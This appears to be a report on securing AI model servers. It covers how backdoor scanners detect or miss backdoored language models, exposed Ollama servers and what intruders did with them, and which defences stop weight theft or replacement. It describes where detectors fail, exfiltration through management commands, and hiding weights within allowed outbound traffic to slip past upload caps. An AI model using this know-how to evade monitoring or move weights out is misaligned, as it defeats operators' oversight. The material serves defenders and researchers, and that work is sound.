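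The paper says the method assumes no knowledge of what the backdoor does. This is true of the search, but the last step used one score to detect fixed responses and another to detect insecure code, so detecting other kinds of misbehaviour would require a suitable score. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best on fixed responses and may miss other types of backdoor. The scanner also needs the model's files, so a passenger or outside auditor couldn't use it on the ferry company's server.

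Only one of the 512 texts involved Harry Potter, which suggests that the scanner's first step could fail on topic-based triggers. However, that experiment didn't use the complete scanner, and it sampled the model differently.

*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody can find a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's goal. A model has countless harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors, such as switching to Spanish on request, so searching for any unusual response would produce many false alarms. The Microsoft results count against the strongest version of this claim, at least for fixed responses, which are easy to recognise as abnormal.

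Knowing what behaviour a backdoor causes isn't enough to detect it reliably either. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested detection on about 800 backdoored models, using the weights and knowledge of the target behaviour but no clean original model. A common method that uses gradients to search for the trigger failed. A method that ranks individual tokens by how often they cause the behaviour worked wherever the backdoor was effective, but no method reliably revealed every backdoor.

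Other scanners compare a fine-tuned model's weights with those of clean models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a method that flagged every backdoored model in the paper. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, because the researchers had trained those two at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each training step). After the researchers rescaled the measurements, it flagged none of the six. The threshold for flagging Qwen models still depends on a single clean model.

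| Method | Backdoored models found | False alarms | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed responses | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | Model files; a fixed trigger |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, insecure code | 5 of 6 | Not reported separately | Same, with a code scanner |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, after rescaling | All in a run of 50 suspects | 0 of 6 | Clean models for comparison |

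Scanners for image generators have had larger tests. *TokenScanner* (2026) raised no false alarms on 120 harmless adapters for each type of attack, which is much stronger evidence of a low false-alarm rate than tests on six or 13 clean models. But that result doesn't carry over to chatbots. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) benchmarked existing detectors that work without clean data on more than 30,000 pre-trained models and found that they failed on most of them.

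A weight scanner also can't find a malicious template, because the backdoor isn't in the weights. If the ferry company has a trusted copy of everything it installed, comparing digests is faster and more reliable than scanning, as long as the server is running the files the company checks.

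## How many servers are open and what intruders have done with them

Published counts of Ollama servers open to the internet differ by a factor of about 40. Cyera estimated about 300,000 in May 2026, according to NewMaxx. In January 2026, the security company SentinelOne and Censys reported 175,108. Rapid7 found 7,675 on 10 November 2026.

Much of the difference comes from how long the researchers scanned. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* counts every host that answered at least once in 293 days. About 63,000 of them (36%) answered only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the observations. Many hosts were on home internet connections, whose addresses often change, so one computer may have been counted several times. Counts that seem to describe a single moment are much closer to Rapid7's. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports 12,000 for February, and Censys'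 *Ollama Drama* reports 10,600.

More than a quarter of the servers in the second of those counts used a port other than Ollama's usual 11434, so a scan of that port alone would miss them. The surveys also differ on where the servers are. China had a little over 30% of SentinelOne's hosts, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* (2026), but Germany led Rapid7's list with 1,306 servers, or 17%.

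Cyera's estimate is 25 times LeakIX's count from three months earlier. Growth can't explain a gap that large, since Censys (2026) reported that exposed AI infrastructure of all kinds grew 63% over nine months. Cyera's estimate may include addresses seen over a longer period.

### Rapid7's scan of model names

Rapid7's count is the smallest of these, but its scan is the most informative about intruders because it recorded the names of the models on each server. According to Cornelißen, Rapid7 read each server's model list and sent no requests to the models. A name normally appears on the list when somebody pulls, creates or copies a model, so a name added by an outsider is evidence that the outsider's management command worked.

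Rapid7 found names that it read as traces of outsiders on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers, or 54.8%.

| Names on the list | Servers | Probable purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Markers such as "verif_sys", some including the server's own address | 3,091 | To record that the server accepts commands |
| Models from a bare IP address and port | 1,817 | To make the server fetch something from the outsider's machine |
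| Models from free tunnelling services or throwaway registries | 1,721 | The same, through an address that is easy to abandon |
| "gpt-4o", "gpt-4" and "claude-3-opus" together | 1,190 | To pass off small models as commercial ones |
| Encoded file paths | 55 | To reach files outside the model store |

The rows add up to 7,874, nearly twice the number of affected servers, so many servers had several kinds of trace.

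When a server pulls a model from an outsider's address, the outsider learns that the server accepts commands from strangers and can open outgoing connections. Outgoing connections are useful to a thief because Ollama's push command needs one too. The outsider learns this even if the pulled model is poor or doesn't run.

Some of the markers dated from June and were still there in November. The servers' owners either had not looked at the model list in five months or had not recognised the markers.

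OpenAI and Anthropic have never released the weights of GPT-4o, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, so the 1,190 servers can't have held the real models. Someone who sells access to other people's servers could use the names to charge more. The names would also let the servers work with software that requests a commercial model by name, because a server returns an error if it receives a request for "gpt-4o" and has no model with that name.

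The 55 servers with file paths are the most worrying group, although they make up only 0.7% of the total. The paths pointed to password files, environment variables and Amazon cloud settings. On ten servers they also pointed to Ollama's private key, which identifies the machine to Ollama's online service. If the owner keeps private models on that service, a thief with the key might be able to download them.

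The method resembles exploitation of Probllama, the path traversal flaw that Ollama fixed in version 0.1.34. Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* notes that Rapid7's read-only scan did not establish whether the servers ran vulnerable versions, whether any attempt succeeded or whether anyone took data. Servers patched against Probllama in 2024 should have rejected the file paths.

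### What a model name can prove

An unfamiliar model name proves that somebody changed the model store, but it is weak evidence of who did it or why. Rapid7 advises operators who can't explain such a name to treat the server as compromised.

The same three model names appear on 1,190 servers, which looks more like the work of one script, or of several people using the same script, than of the servers' owners. An owner might have a reason to copy an open model to the name "gpt-4o", since some programs work only with OpenAI's model names, but that would hardly explain the same three names on so many servers.

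Security researchers are probably another source of this activity. *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs*, from the internet-scanning monitor GreyNoise, describes a campaign from October 2025 to January 2026 that made Ollama servers pull from addresses set up to log any connection. The requests came from 62 IP addresses in 27 countries, and 99% of them shared one software fingerprint. GreyNoise judged that the senders were probably researchers or people hunting for bug rewards. Some of Rapid7's markers could easily have come from similar work, which is still unauthorised when the server belongs to someone else.

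A model name that contains an outsider's address doesn't even show whether the model was pushed to that address or pulled from it. Before pushing the translation agency's "house-style", a thief makes a renamed copy, which would look the same on the list as a model that somebody had pulled. A researcher could compare the suspicious entry's digest with those of the other models on the server, and a match would suggest that the entry was a copy made for an upload. Neither Cornelißen nor Ransomfeed mentions such a comparison.

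The 54.8% could be too low, because an intruder can delete an entry afterwards. It could also be too high if the scan included decoys, since a decoy that accepts every command collects traces quickly. Rapid7 warned that exposure statistics should exclude likely decoys, but it is unclear from Ransomfeed's summary whether the 7,675 count excludes them.

Rapid7 found that about 79% of the servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. The weights of these models aren't on the server, so an intruder can't copy them from there. If the owner has signed in, a stranger might be able to run up usage, and possibly charges, on the owner's account. Rapid7 found no case of this, and the listing doesn't prove that anyone had signed in.

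### What visitors do on decoy servers

Scans find only traces of intrusions, so researchers also run honeypots, decoy servers that record the commands visitors send. GreyNoise's Ollama honeypots recorded 91,403 "attack sessions" between October 2025 and January 2026.

The session count makes the activity sound more serious than it was. Two IP addresses produced 80,469 of the sessions, or 88%, in the eleven days from 28 December. They requested more than 73 different models and sent harmless questions, such as how many states the United States has. The answers show whether a model is present and help identify it.

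Researchers disagree about what the questions were for. GreyNoise thinks the senders were professionals building a target list for later attacks, partly because both addresses had a history of exploiting known flaws. IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026) reports that Didier Stevens of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, saw the same question on his own systems and thought the senders wanted to find open models, "Not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them". Both could be right, since a list of open models is useful to both resellers and attackers. Zenity's *Scanning for AI* describes tens of thousands of similar requests to the security company's decoys between February and June 2026, none of which tried to exploit a flaw.

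Later cases fit Stevens's explanation better. In an operation that Pillar Security named Bizarre Bazaar, people scanned for open Ollama and vLLM servers, tested the quality of their answers and sold access at a discount, according to The Hacker News. Zenity's *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three operators who, between March and May 2026, used the company's decoys as free models for their own tools. Two of the tools were automated programs for breaking into computers.

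*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) gives the fullest account of such a case, which Clark's team at the security company Sysdig recorded on 12 June. Someone connected a hacking tool to an open Ollama server and left it running for about eight and a half hours. The tool sent the model instructions for each stage of an attack, such as identifying a target's software or finding passwords in a stolen file. All the targets were on private practice networks, and Sysdig says the purpose is unclear. The user seems to have been developing the tool and using the open server to avoid paying for a model.

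The tool requested at least seven models by name, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Ollama can't run. Clark takes this as a sign that the tool's developer had simply switched it from a paid service to the free server. The intruder exploited no flaw and used only the inference interface. Nothing in Clark's account suggests that the intruder was interested in the weights.

### Attacks that went beyond free use

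The security company Akamai recorded an attack through Ollama's create command, also on a honeypot. One request told the model to download and run an installer script, and another put commands in a chat template. The script would have installed a program that mines the cryptocurrency Monero, uses at most half the processor and disguises itself as part of Linux. The program also lets its controller run commands with the permissions of Ollama's account, which can read and write the model store.

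Of the recorded attacks, this one came closest to the weights, but Akamai's account doesn't show that a genuine Ollama server would have run the script. The create command stores a system message or template as text. A model can output a request for a download, but another program has to carry it out. More than 48% of SentinelOne's hosts advertised tool calling, which in Ollama means only that the model can make such requests. The attackers may have sent the command to every server they found in case a few were connected to software that would carry out the model's requests.

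Attackers have tried to exploit TorchServe's download flaw, CVE-2023-43654. GCVE's *TorchServe Server-Side Request Forgery* (2023) includes data on these attempts from honeypots run by the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks attacks on the internet. Shadowserver first saw an attempt on 26 November 2025, more than two years after the flaw became public and about three months after PyTorch archived the code. On 20 October 2026 it recorded 48 connections, apparently from three sources, compared with an average of about one source a day over the previous 90 days.

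The record marks the flaw as "exploited", but its evidence is attempts against decoys, and its stated confidence is 70%. CISA has not added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. In October 2026 the flaw's EPSS score, the estimated chance of attempted exploitation, was about 42%, well below the 92.37% that SonicWall had reported. Attempts continue at a low rate, so old, open TorchServe installations may still be attacked.

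*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on AI gateways, programs that pass requests on to one or more models. The intruders collected credentials, set up ways to keep their access and mined cryptocurrency. Gateways don't normally hold weights, but the credentials on them might give access to storage that does.

### No confirmed theft or backdooring of weights

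Researchers have shown that an outsider could copy or backdoor a model's weights through a management interface, but none of these accounts records a confirmed case. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes how a web page could use DNS rebinding to plant lasting instructions in an Ollama model on a Windows machine running NVIDIA's NemoClaw. This was a disclosed weakness rather than an attack, and it affected the model's instructions, not its weights.

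The methods behind these accounts would miss most thefts, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety. Honeypots have no secret model to steal. An outside scan shows the server's model list, but pushing a model elsewhere leaves the original in place. A theft would leave signs such as a large upload and perhaps a line in the server's log, but Clark points out that owners usually aren't watching their open servers.

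Backdoors are also hard to find in a scan. A researcher could look for a well-known model name with an unfamiliar digest, but an owner who adds a system message changes the digest too. The scan would list many customised models without showing which ones an outsider had altered.

Most of the open servers also give a thief little reason to copy the weights. In SentinelOne's data, the three most common model families are Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2, all of which are free to download. Their order is the same whether the researchers count hosts, observations or days online. An intruder who finds an 8-billion-weight Llama on a stranger's computer can gain by using the processor, as the recorded intruders did.

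These servers are therefore weak evidence of what would happen to one with a secret model. The owner of valuable weights has more reason to put the server behind a firewall or a login, which makes theft through an open port less likely. But the model would also attract more skilled and patient attackers, who would probably not leave a marker on the model list. Data from 7,675 mostly ordinary Ollama servers can't show which effect is larger. Companies with secret models may also run them on vLLM, Triton or their own software, which Rapid7's figures for Ollama don't cover.

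Grouping models by family also hides some private ones. If the translation agency had trained its "house-style" model from Llama, a survey by family would count it as another Llama. LeakIX lists privately fine-tuned models among what an outsider could take, and found servers with more than 30 models, but neither it nor SentinelOne reports how many models were private.

The best evidence about access comes from the 1,817 servers in Rapid7's scan that held models whose names indicate they came from bare IP addresses. If Rapid7 has interpreted the names correctly, each of those servers carried out a stranger's management command and connected to a stranger's machine. The same stranger could also have used the push command to copy any model stored there, unless a proxy or firewall blocked that command.

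## Which defences stop reading and which stop replacement

To copy a model, an outsider has to get its weights out of the server. They can replace the model by loading other weights or by making the server switch to a model it already has. A defence can therefore work well against one of these attacks and do nothing about the other.

Suppose an insurer has trained an open model with 70 billion weights on thirty years of claims. Its staff use the model internally, and customers reach it through a form on the website. A rival might want to copy the model, and a fraudster might want to change it to approve certain claims.

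### Keeping strangers away from the commands

Requiring a login on every path would stop strangers from sending management commands, and so prevent them from reading or replacing weights by that route. Someone with a valid login could still misuse it, so the server needs separate credentials for customers and administrators. TorchServe's tokens provide this separation, but vLLM's single API key doesn't. A login requirement doesn't help if the login check itself is flawed or if the operator loads a malicious model.

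Because these servers often have a missing or partial login, many operators have to add one in front of the server. vLLM's developers consider a reverse proxy with a list of permitted paths the most effective approach. The proxy can also enforce rate limits and keep logs. If the insurer's list contained only the chat path, the proxy would reject Ollama's push and create commands and Triton's command for registering shared memory. Someone would have to update the list whenever the insurer wanted a new feature. With Ollama, the proxy would also need to check which model each request names, since a chat request can load a different one.

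Operators can put management commands on a separate network that only administrators' machines can join. This is easiest with TorchServe, which has its own management port. The other servers need a firewall or proxy to split the traffic. For Triton's gRPC port, NVIDIA recommends mutual TLS, in which the client and server each prove their identity with a certificate, if no gateway protects the server. Mutual TLS is off by default.

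Server-side request forgery can bypass a separate network, so vLLM's developers advise operators to list the domains from which the server may fetch pictures and videos. They also suggest turning off redirects, since a permitted site could otherwise redirect the server to an internal address. The main drawback of a separate network is inconvenience, because administrators and any automated tool that installs models must connect to it first. That access makes the tool a target.

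### Locking the set of models

NVIDIA recommends leaving Triton in NONE mode unless the operator needs to change models while the server runs, and warns that allowing such changes can lead to arbitrary code execution. TorchServe and vLLM have similar switches, but Ollama doesn't appear to have one.

Turning off run-time changes stops replacement through the official commands. It prevents theft only on servers such as TorchServe, where loading a model also runs the model's code. Each new model then requires a restart. To avoid an interruption, an operator could start a second server with the new model and then move the traffic over, but this would take twice the GPUs for a few minutes. Reinforcement learning can't work with run-time changes turned off, because it changes the weights after every round.

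Read-only storage prevents even code running inside the server from overwriting the model files. An intruder could still read the weights or change the copy in memory, though that change would last only until the next restart. NVIDIA's example of running Triton with low privileges uses an account with user ID 1000 but doesn't mount the model repository as read-only. On many Linux machines, the first user account also has ID 1000, so if that user created the repository, Triton would have permission to overwrite it. Adding a read-only option to the mount prevents this.

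vLLM also needs a cache that it can write to. An intruder who can't alter the model folder might leave code in the cache for vLLM to run at the next start. Deleting the cache before each start would prevent this, but the server would take longer to load.

With Ollama, read-only storage would probably stop theft by push too, because the server couldn't save the renamed copy that the thief needs. Pull and create would also fail, so the insurer would have to add models from another machine.

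### Checking what the server loads

TorchServe's allowed_urls setting is an allow-list of model sources. It works well for an operator who keeps models on one company server, but badly if the list contains all of Hugging Face, where anyone can publish. To exploit the vLLM flaws, an attacker needed only a repository with an attractive name, and a firewall that allows Hugging Face's domain allows every repository on it.

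A safer arrangement is to download each model once on a separate machine, inspect it and copy it to an internal store. The server then needs no internet access. This would have stopped the version of the vLLM attack that kept its malicious code in a second repository, because vLLM couldn't have fetched that code. Code in the model's own folder would still have run unless someone found it during the inspection.

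A digital signature shows that a file came from the holder of a particular private key and that nobody has changed it since. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body within the Linux Foundation, released a model-signing tool in 2025. It works like this:

1. The tool computes the digest of every file in the model's folder and lists them.
2. The publisher signs the list, either with a private key or with a short-lived certificate tied to an identity such as a work account.
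3. Before loading the model, the operator's software computes the digests again, compares them with the list, and checks that the signature belongs to someone the operator trusts.

The third step would fail if the fraudster changed one weight in the insurer's stored model. It would also fail if the fraudster substituted a new chat template or adapter, as long as the insurer had signed the original. Checking a 140 GB model at 2 GB per second would take 70 seconds.

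Signing has several gaps:

- It doesn't stop anyone from reading the weights.
- It says nothing about whether the signed model is safe, since a publisher can sign a model with a backdoor.
- It can't detect weights that somebody sends straight into memory, as with vLLM's update commands.
- An old version of the model still has a valid signature, so an intruder could switch the server back to it.

If the insurer verifies the folder on Monday and the server loads it on Friday, someone could change it in between. Read-only storage prevents this, or the server can run the check itself when it loads the model. Triton can run plug-ins called repository agents at that point, and an operator could put the check in one. NVIDIA warns that the folder holding these plug-ins also needs protection, because an untrusted file there could run code.

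### Isolating the serving process

NVIDIA states that Triton has no security sandbox for the code that comes with a model. Operators therefore have to limit the process from outside, by running it in a container, under an account with few permissions, and restricting its network access.

Isolation protects everything except the model the server is running. If the insurer gave each model its own container with its own storage folder, an intruder who took over the claims model couldn't reach the fraud-detection model. They could still copy the claims model, because the process has to read the weights to use them. Separate containers also make it harder for models to share GPUs.

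An operator could strengthen isolation by splitting the server into two processes. The first, without access to the weights, would receive requests and decode images and videos. The second, running under another account, would hold the model and accept only numbers from the first. The crafted-video attack on vLLM would then have given the intruder control of only the first process, and they would have needed another flaw to reach the weights.

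### How long does it take to copy 70 billion weights?

The insurer's model takes up 140 GB at two bytes per weight. A thief with a 1 gigabit per second connection could copy it in about 19 minutes. If the insurer capped the server's outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, the copy would take about 31 hours.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
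| All the weights, two bytes each | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 31 hours | 13 days |
| The same weights rounded to 4 bits | 35 GB | 5 minutes | 8 hours | 3 days |
| A LoRA adapter with 2% as many weights | 2.8 GB | 22 seconds | 37 minutes | 6 hours |

The 4-bit row matters because a thief doesn't need a perfect copy. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND advises developers to assume that thieves will take 4-bit copies, which still perform decently. It also recommends leaving a large safety margin by treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are in memory. For the insurer that means 14 GB, which would take about three hours to copy at 10 megabits per second.

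The adapter row covers the case where the insurer kept the weights it trained in an adapter on top of a public model. The thief could then download the public model from Hugging Face and would need to steal only the 2.8 GB adapter.

A cap on outgoing traffic only slows the theft of model weights, so somebody has to notice it before the copying finishes. Thirty-one hours is probably long enough for that on a working day, but not over a weekend when nobody is reading the alerts.

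### Why the cap can't be zero

A model server has to send its answers. If 1,000 of the insurer's customers are reading answers at once, each at 30 tokens a second and about four bytes per token, the text takes roughly 1 megabit per second. Many servers also wrap each streamed token in a couple of hundred bytes of labels, which adds about 48 megabits per second. The insurer would need a gateway inside the protected network to remove the wrapping before it could set a low cap on outbound traffic.

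An intruder who controls the server can hide weights in the traffic that the cap allows. If the cap is 2 megabits per second and normal traffic is 1, the intruder could use the spare capacity to copy the 4-bit weights in about three days, but this would double the traffic. Adding only 5% to normal traffic would be much harder to spot, but the copy would take about 65 days.

The problem is worse for very popular services. In February 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. At four tokens for every three words and two bytes per token, that is about 270 GB a day. At that rate, ordinary answers would add up to the size of a 1 TB model in less than four days.

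*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an early forum post in favour of upload caps, argues that they might protect the weights even if attackers fully controlled the inference servers. Caps are relatively simple to enforce because they don't depend on the server's own software. The post argues that even where a strict cap isn't feasible, a thief would have to use a substantial share of the outgoing traffic, which is also an obstacle.

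None of this hinders replacement, because the new data travels into the server. The fraudster could upload a 2.8 GB adapter or a chat template of a few kilobytes. Switching a server to an older version of the model takes one short command. A cap on incoming traffic would slow the upload of a whole model but would hardly affect these smaller changes.

Blocking the connections that a server starts is often easier than capping its traffic. A server that only answers requests has little reason to open connections once its model is in place. This block would stop an Ollama server from pushing a model to a stranger's registry or pulling one from it. NVIDIA recommends restricting outgoing traffic, but only to limit the damage when a check on user input fails. The firewall instructions in vLLM's guide cover only incoming connections.

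### The limits that RAND proposes

RAND sorts protections into five security levels by the attackers they can probably stop. The third covers criminal groups and dishonest employees, and the fourth covers most routine operations by the leading state-backed hackers.

At the third level, RAND offers an output cap as one of several ways to let researchers work with the weights. They can run any code on a secure machine, but its total output over a year must stay below about 1% of the size of the weights. Other researchers get narrow interfaces that return only a model's output, or work in a room with no network connection. RAND warns that an interface can leak a model even if it returns very little at a time. A command that reads one weight by its position can extract the whole model if someone runs it often enough. SGLang once had a similar command.

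As an example of a personal quota, RAND suggests that up to 50 approved researchers could each receive 1 GB of output a month, which is hard to reconcile with its 1% target. One researcher would need decades to copy a 1 TB model. But attackers who controlled all 50 accounts would get 50 GB a month and could finish a 4-bit copy of 250 GB in five months. RAND accepts that several researchers might use their full quotas for theft and relies on the delay.

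At the fourth level, the cap covers every connection out of the protected system, and the hardware enforces it, for example through cables with limited capacity. RAND gives a yearly cap of 5% of the weights' size as an example and says the right figure needs more research. For the insurer's 140 GB model, 5% a year is about 55 tokens a second, enough to keep up with two fast readers. For a 1 TB model it is about 400 tokens a second, but a machine large enough to run such a model can usually produce several times that. A busy public service would have to spread its traffic over many separately protected copies or accept a much higher cap.

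The 32 experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about these limits. Some thought they were incredibly useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. The arithmetic suggests that both could be right about different systems. A research machine can work under a tight cap because a person can read only so much, but a tight cap is mostly unworkable for a public chatbot.

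### What Anthropic has said about its own limits

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had limited how fast data can leave its systems. Of the more than 100 security controls in the announcement, it singled out this one as more specific to model weights. The accompanying report calls the limits preliminary and experimental. The company expected to eventually set them low enough that thieves would have great difficulty copying the weights before being detected, even if they had already broken into much of its system. It has published neither the limits nor any test of them. It did report that setting them also helped by forcing its staff to find out how data was leaving its systems.

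An intruder could still hide weights inside answers, so Rinberg and colleagues have proposed verifying inference in addition to the limits. A trusted copy of the model runs on a separate machine and receives a sample of the real requests. If the trusted copy is very unlikely to have produced the answers that the server sent, somebody may have tampered with the server. The check has to allow some variation because of small differences in GPU arithmetic, and a patient thief could hide a little data within that variation.

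Inference verification also helps against replacement, unlike the limits. If the fraudster swapped the insurer's model, the server's answers would stop matching the trusted copy's, even if the files on disk were unchanged. A backdoor would show up only in a request that contained the trigger, but because the insurer would be checking real requests instead of its own test questions, it would have some chance of catching an attack in progress.

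Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported in October 2026 that the company had built a prototype that checks whether its live service's answers come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all the tokens that pass between its internal systems, which caught one rare, harmless error. The roadmap doesn't specify how much of the traffic the prototype checks or how small a change it can detect.

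In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, according to the same update, it had built test environments to measure how much such networks would slow its work, and it planned to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future". It had put less effort into physical security to match.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing runs a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor whose memory the hardware encrypts, so the machine's owner can't normally read the program or its data. Attestation lets someone elsewhere check what is running there. The hardware signs a report of the software that started in the environment, and a key server releases the key that decrypts the weights only if the report matches an approved version.

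If the insurer encrypted its weights on disk, a cloud provider's employee or a thief with a copy of the disk would have only encrypted weights. Encryption that includes an integrity check can also help against replacement, because the server will refuse weights that someone without the key has altered.

Attestation shows which software started, but not whether an outsider has since taken control of it. An approved copy of Triton 25.06 would have passed the check and still had the flaws in Wiz's chain, and an approved copy of Ollama would still carry out push commands. RAND therefore attaches conditions:

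- The hardware has to resist physical attacks.
- The key to the weights has to come from inside the protected area and never leave it.
- The area may run only signed code that somebody has audited, and this code may output nothing except the model's answers.

The last condition provides much of the protection against theft through a management interface. It rules out servers that have a push command or run Python files from a model's folder. Few operators could meet it with the four open-source servers, because auditing that much code would be a huge task.

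The experts in RAND's study overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, but in mid-2024 RAND considered it not yet ready for production on GPUs. GPU versions then had no protection against physical attacks. Such attacks were still a concern in October 2025, when researchers published TEE.fail, which extracts keys from Intel's and AMD's protected areas through a device attached to the server's memory connections. The attack requires physical access to the server, so a dishonest data centre employee might be able to carry it out, but an outsider on the internet couldn't.

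### Which defences would have stopped the four attacks?

The table assumes that the operator had set up each defence correctly before the attack. "Yes" means that the attack would have failed.

| Defence | ShellTorch | Ollama theft by push | Triton chain | vLLM loading flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login on every path | Yes | Yes | Yes for strangers, no for customers | No |
| Separate management network | Yes | Yes, with a proxy | Only if shared-memory commands are on it too | No |
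| Run-time changes off | Yes | No such switch | No | No |
| Read-only model storage | Probably | Probably | No | No |
| Allow-list of model sources | Yes | No | No | Yes, if it names trusted repositories |
| Signature check at load | Yes, but TorchServe has none built in | No | No | Yes, unless a trusted signer is malicious |
| Isolated serving process | No | No | No | No |
| Block on connections the server starts | Yes | Yes | No | Only for code in a second repository |
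| Cap on outgoing traffic | Slows theft | Slows theft | Slows theft | Slows theft |
| Confidential computing | Only if it rejects unapproved code | Only if the approved software can't push | No | Only if it rejects unapproved code |

Operators had many ways to stop ShellTorch and the Ollama theft, and most of them took little effort. The Triton chain was the hardest to stop, because it used an ordinary client's access and a flaw in code that the operator trusted, but filtering the commands that clients can send would have stopped it. The vLLM flaws need a very different defence, because the attack arrived with a model that the operator chose to load.

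Isolation has a "no" in every column, but it would have limited the damage from the three attacks that ran code. RAND asks for at least two independent layers at its third security level, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. The insurer could sensibly combine a proxy that filters commands with a rule to load only signed models from an internal store. Together they cover all four columns, and a mistake in one doesn't weaken the other.

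### How much of this applies to closed models

Developers of closed models publish little about their serving software. Anthropic leaves parts of its roadmap out of the public version, partly to avoid helping attackers. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a developer's servers have anything like Ollama's push command or vLLM's weight-update commands.

The most common mistake on open-source servers is leaving a management port open to the internet with no login. A company with a large security team is unlikely to do this, so it probably matters least there. The design mistakes seem more likely to occur in such a company's own servers. vLLM's developers had to repeat one check in every piece of code that loads a model, and Triton's developers treated knowing a hard-to-guess name as permission. Mistakes like these can occur in any large program that changes quickly, whether or not its code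 is public.

RAND does treat open-source machine-learning software as a risk to such companies, and cites ShellTorch in its notes on real attacks. At its third security level, code that touches the weights should use as little outside software as possible. At the fourth, RAND says that popular machine-learning platforms probably wouldn't pass a strict security review because they depend on so many other programs. A developer who followed that advice would run something much smaller than vLLM or Triton, or spend heavily on securing them.

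The lessons may matter more for spare copies than for the main service. RAND points out that securing one copy well helps little if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. A research team that starts vLLM in development mode to train a new model creates such a copy. RAND would allow only 20 people to copy the weights and give 50 people direct access on an isolated network. It also mentions the leaks of Meta's first Llama model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both came from copies the companies had shared with outsiders, not from a break-in through a server.

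Closed models also run on other companies' machines. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its cloud providers, and concludes that Anthropic is probably breaking its promise to withstand corporate spies at those providers. The first claim is sound, but the conclusion is hard to assess without knowing the providers' controls. An Anthropic security executive has replied to the post. In its 2025 report, Anthropic says that partners who host its models must have equivalent protections, including integrity checks and an approval step before they deploy a model.

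A cap on outgoing traffic works best for the largest models, because they take longer to copy. The cap doesn't protect the ideas behind them. In a later report, RAND notes that knowledge of how to build a model can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

Replacement has received less attention than theft. RAND's 2024 report excludes model integrity from its scope, although it notes that developers could cover integrity more broadly by extending the regular checks it describes, which compare security software with a trusted copy. Anthropic's 2025 security standard also focused on theft. That has begun to change. The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June counts malicious modification of a model's weights, as well as theft, as a critical safety incident, and its roadmap now also aims to prevent "sabotage and/or manipulation".
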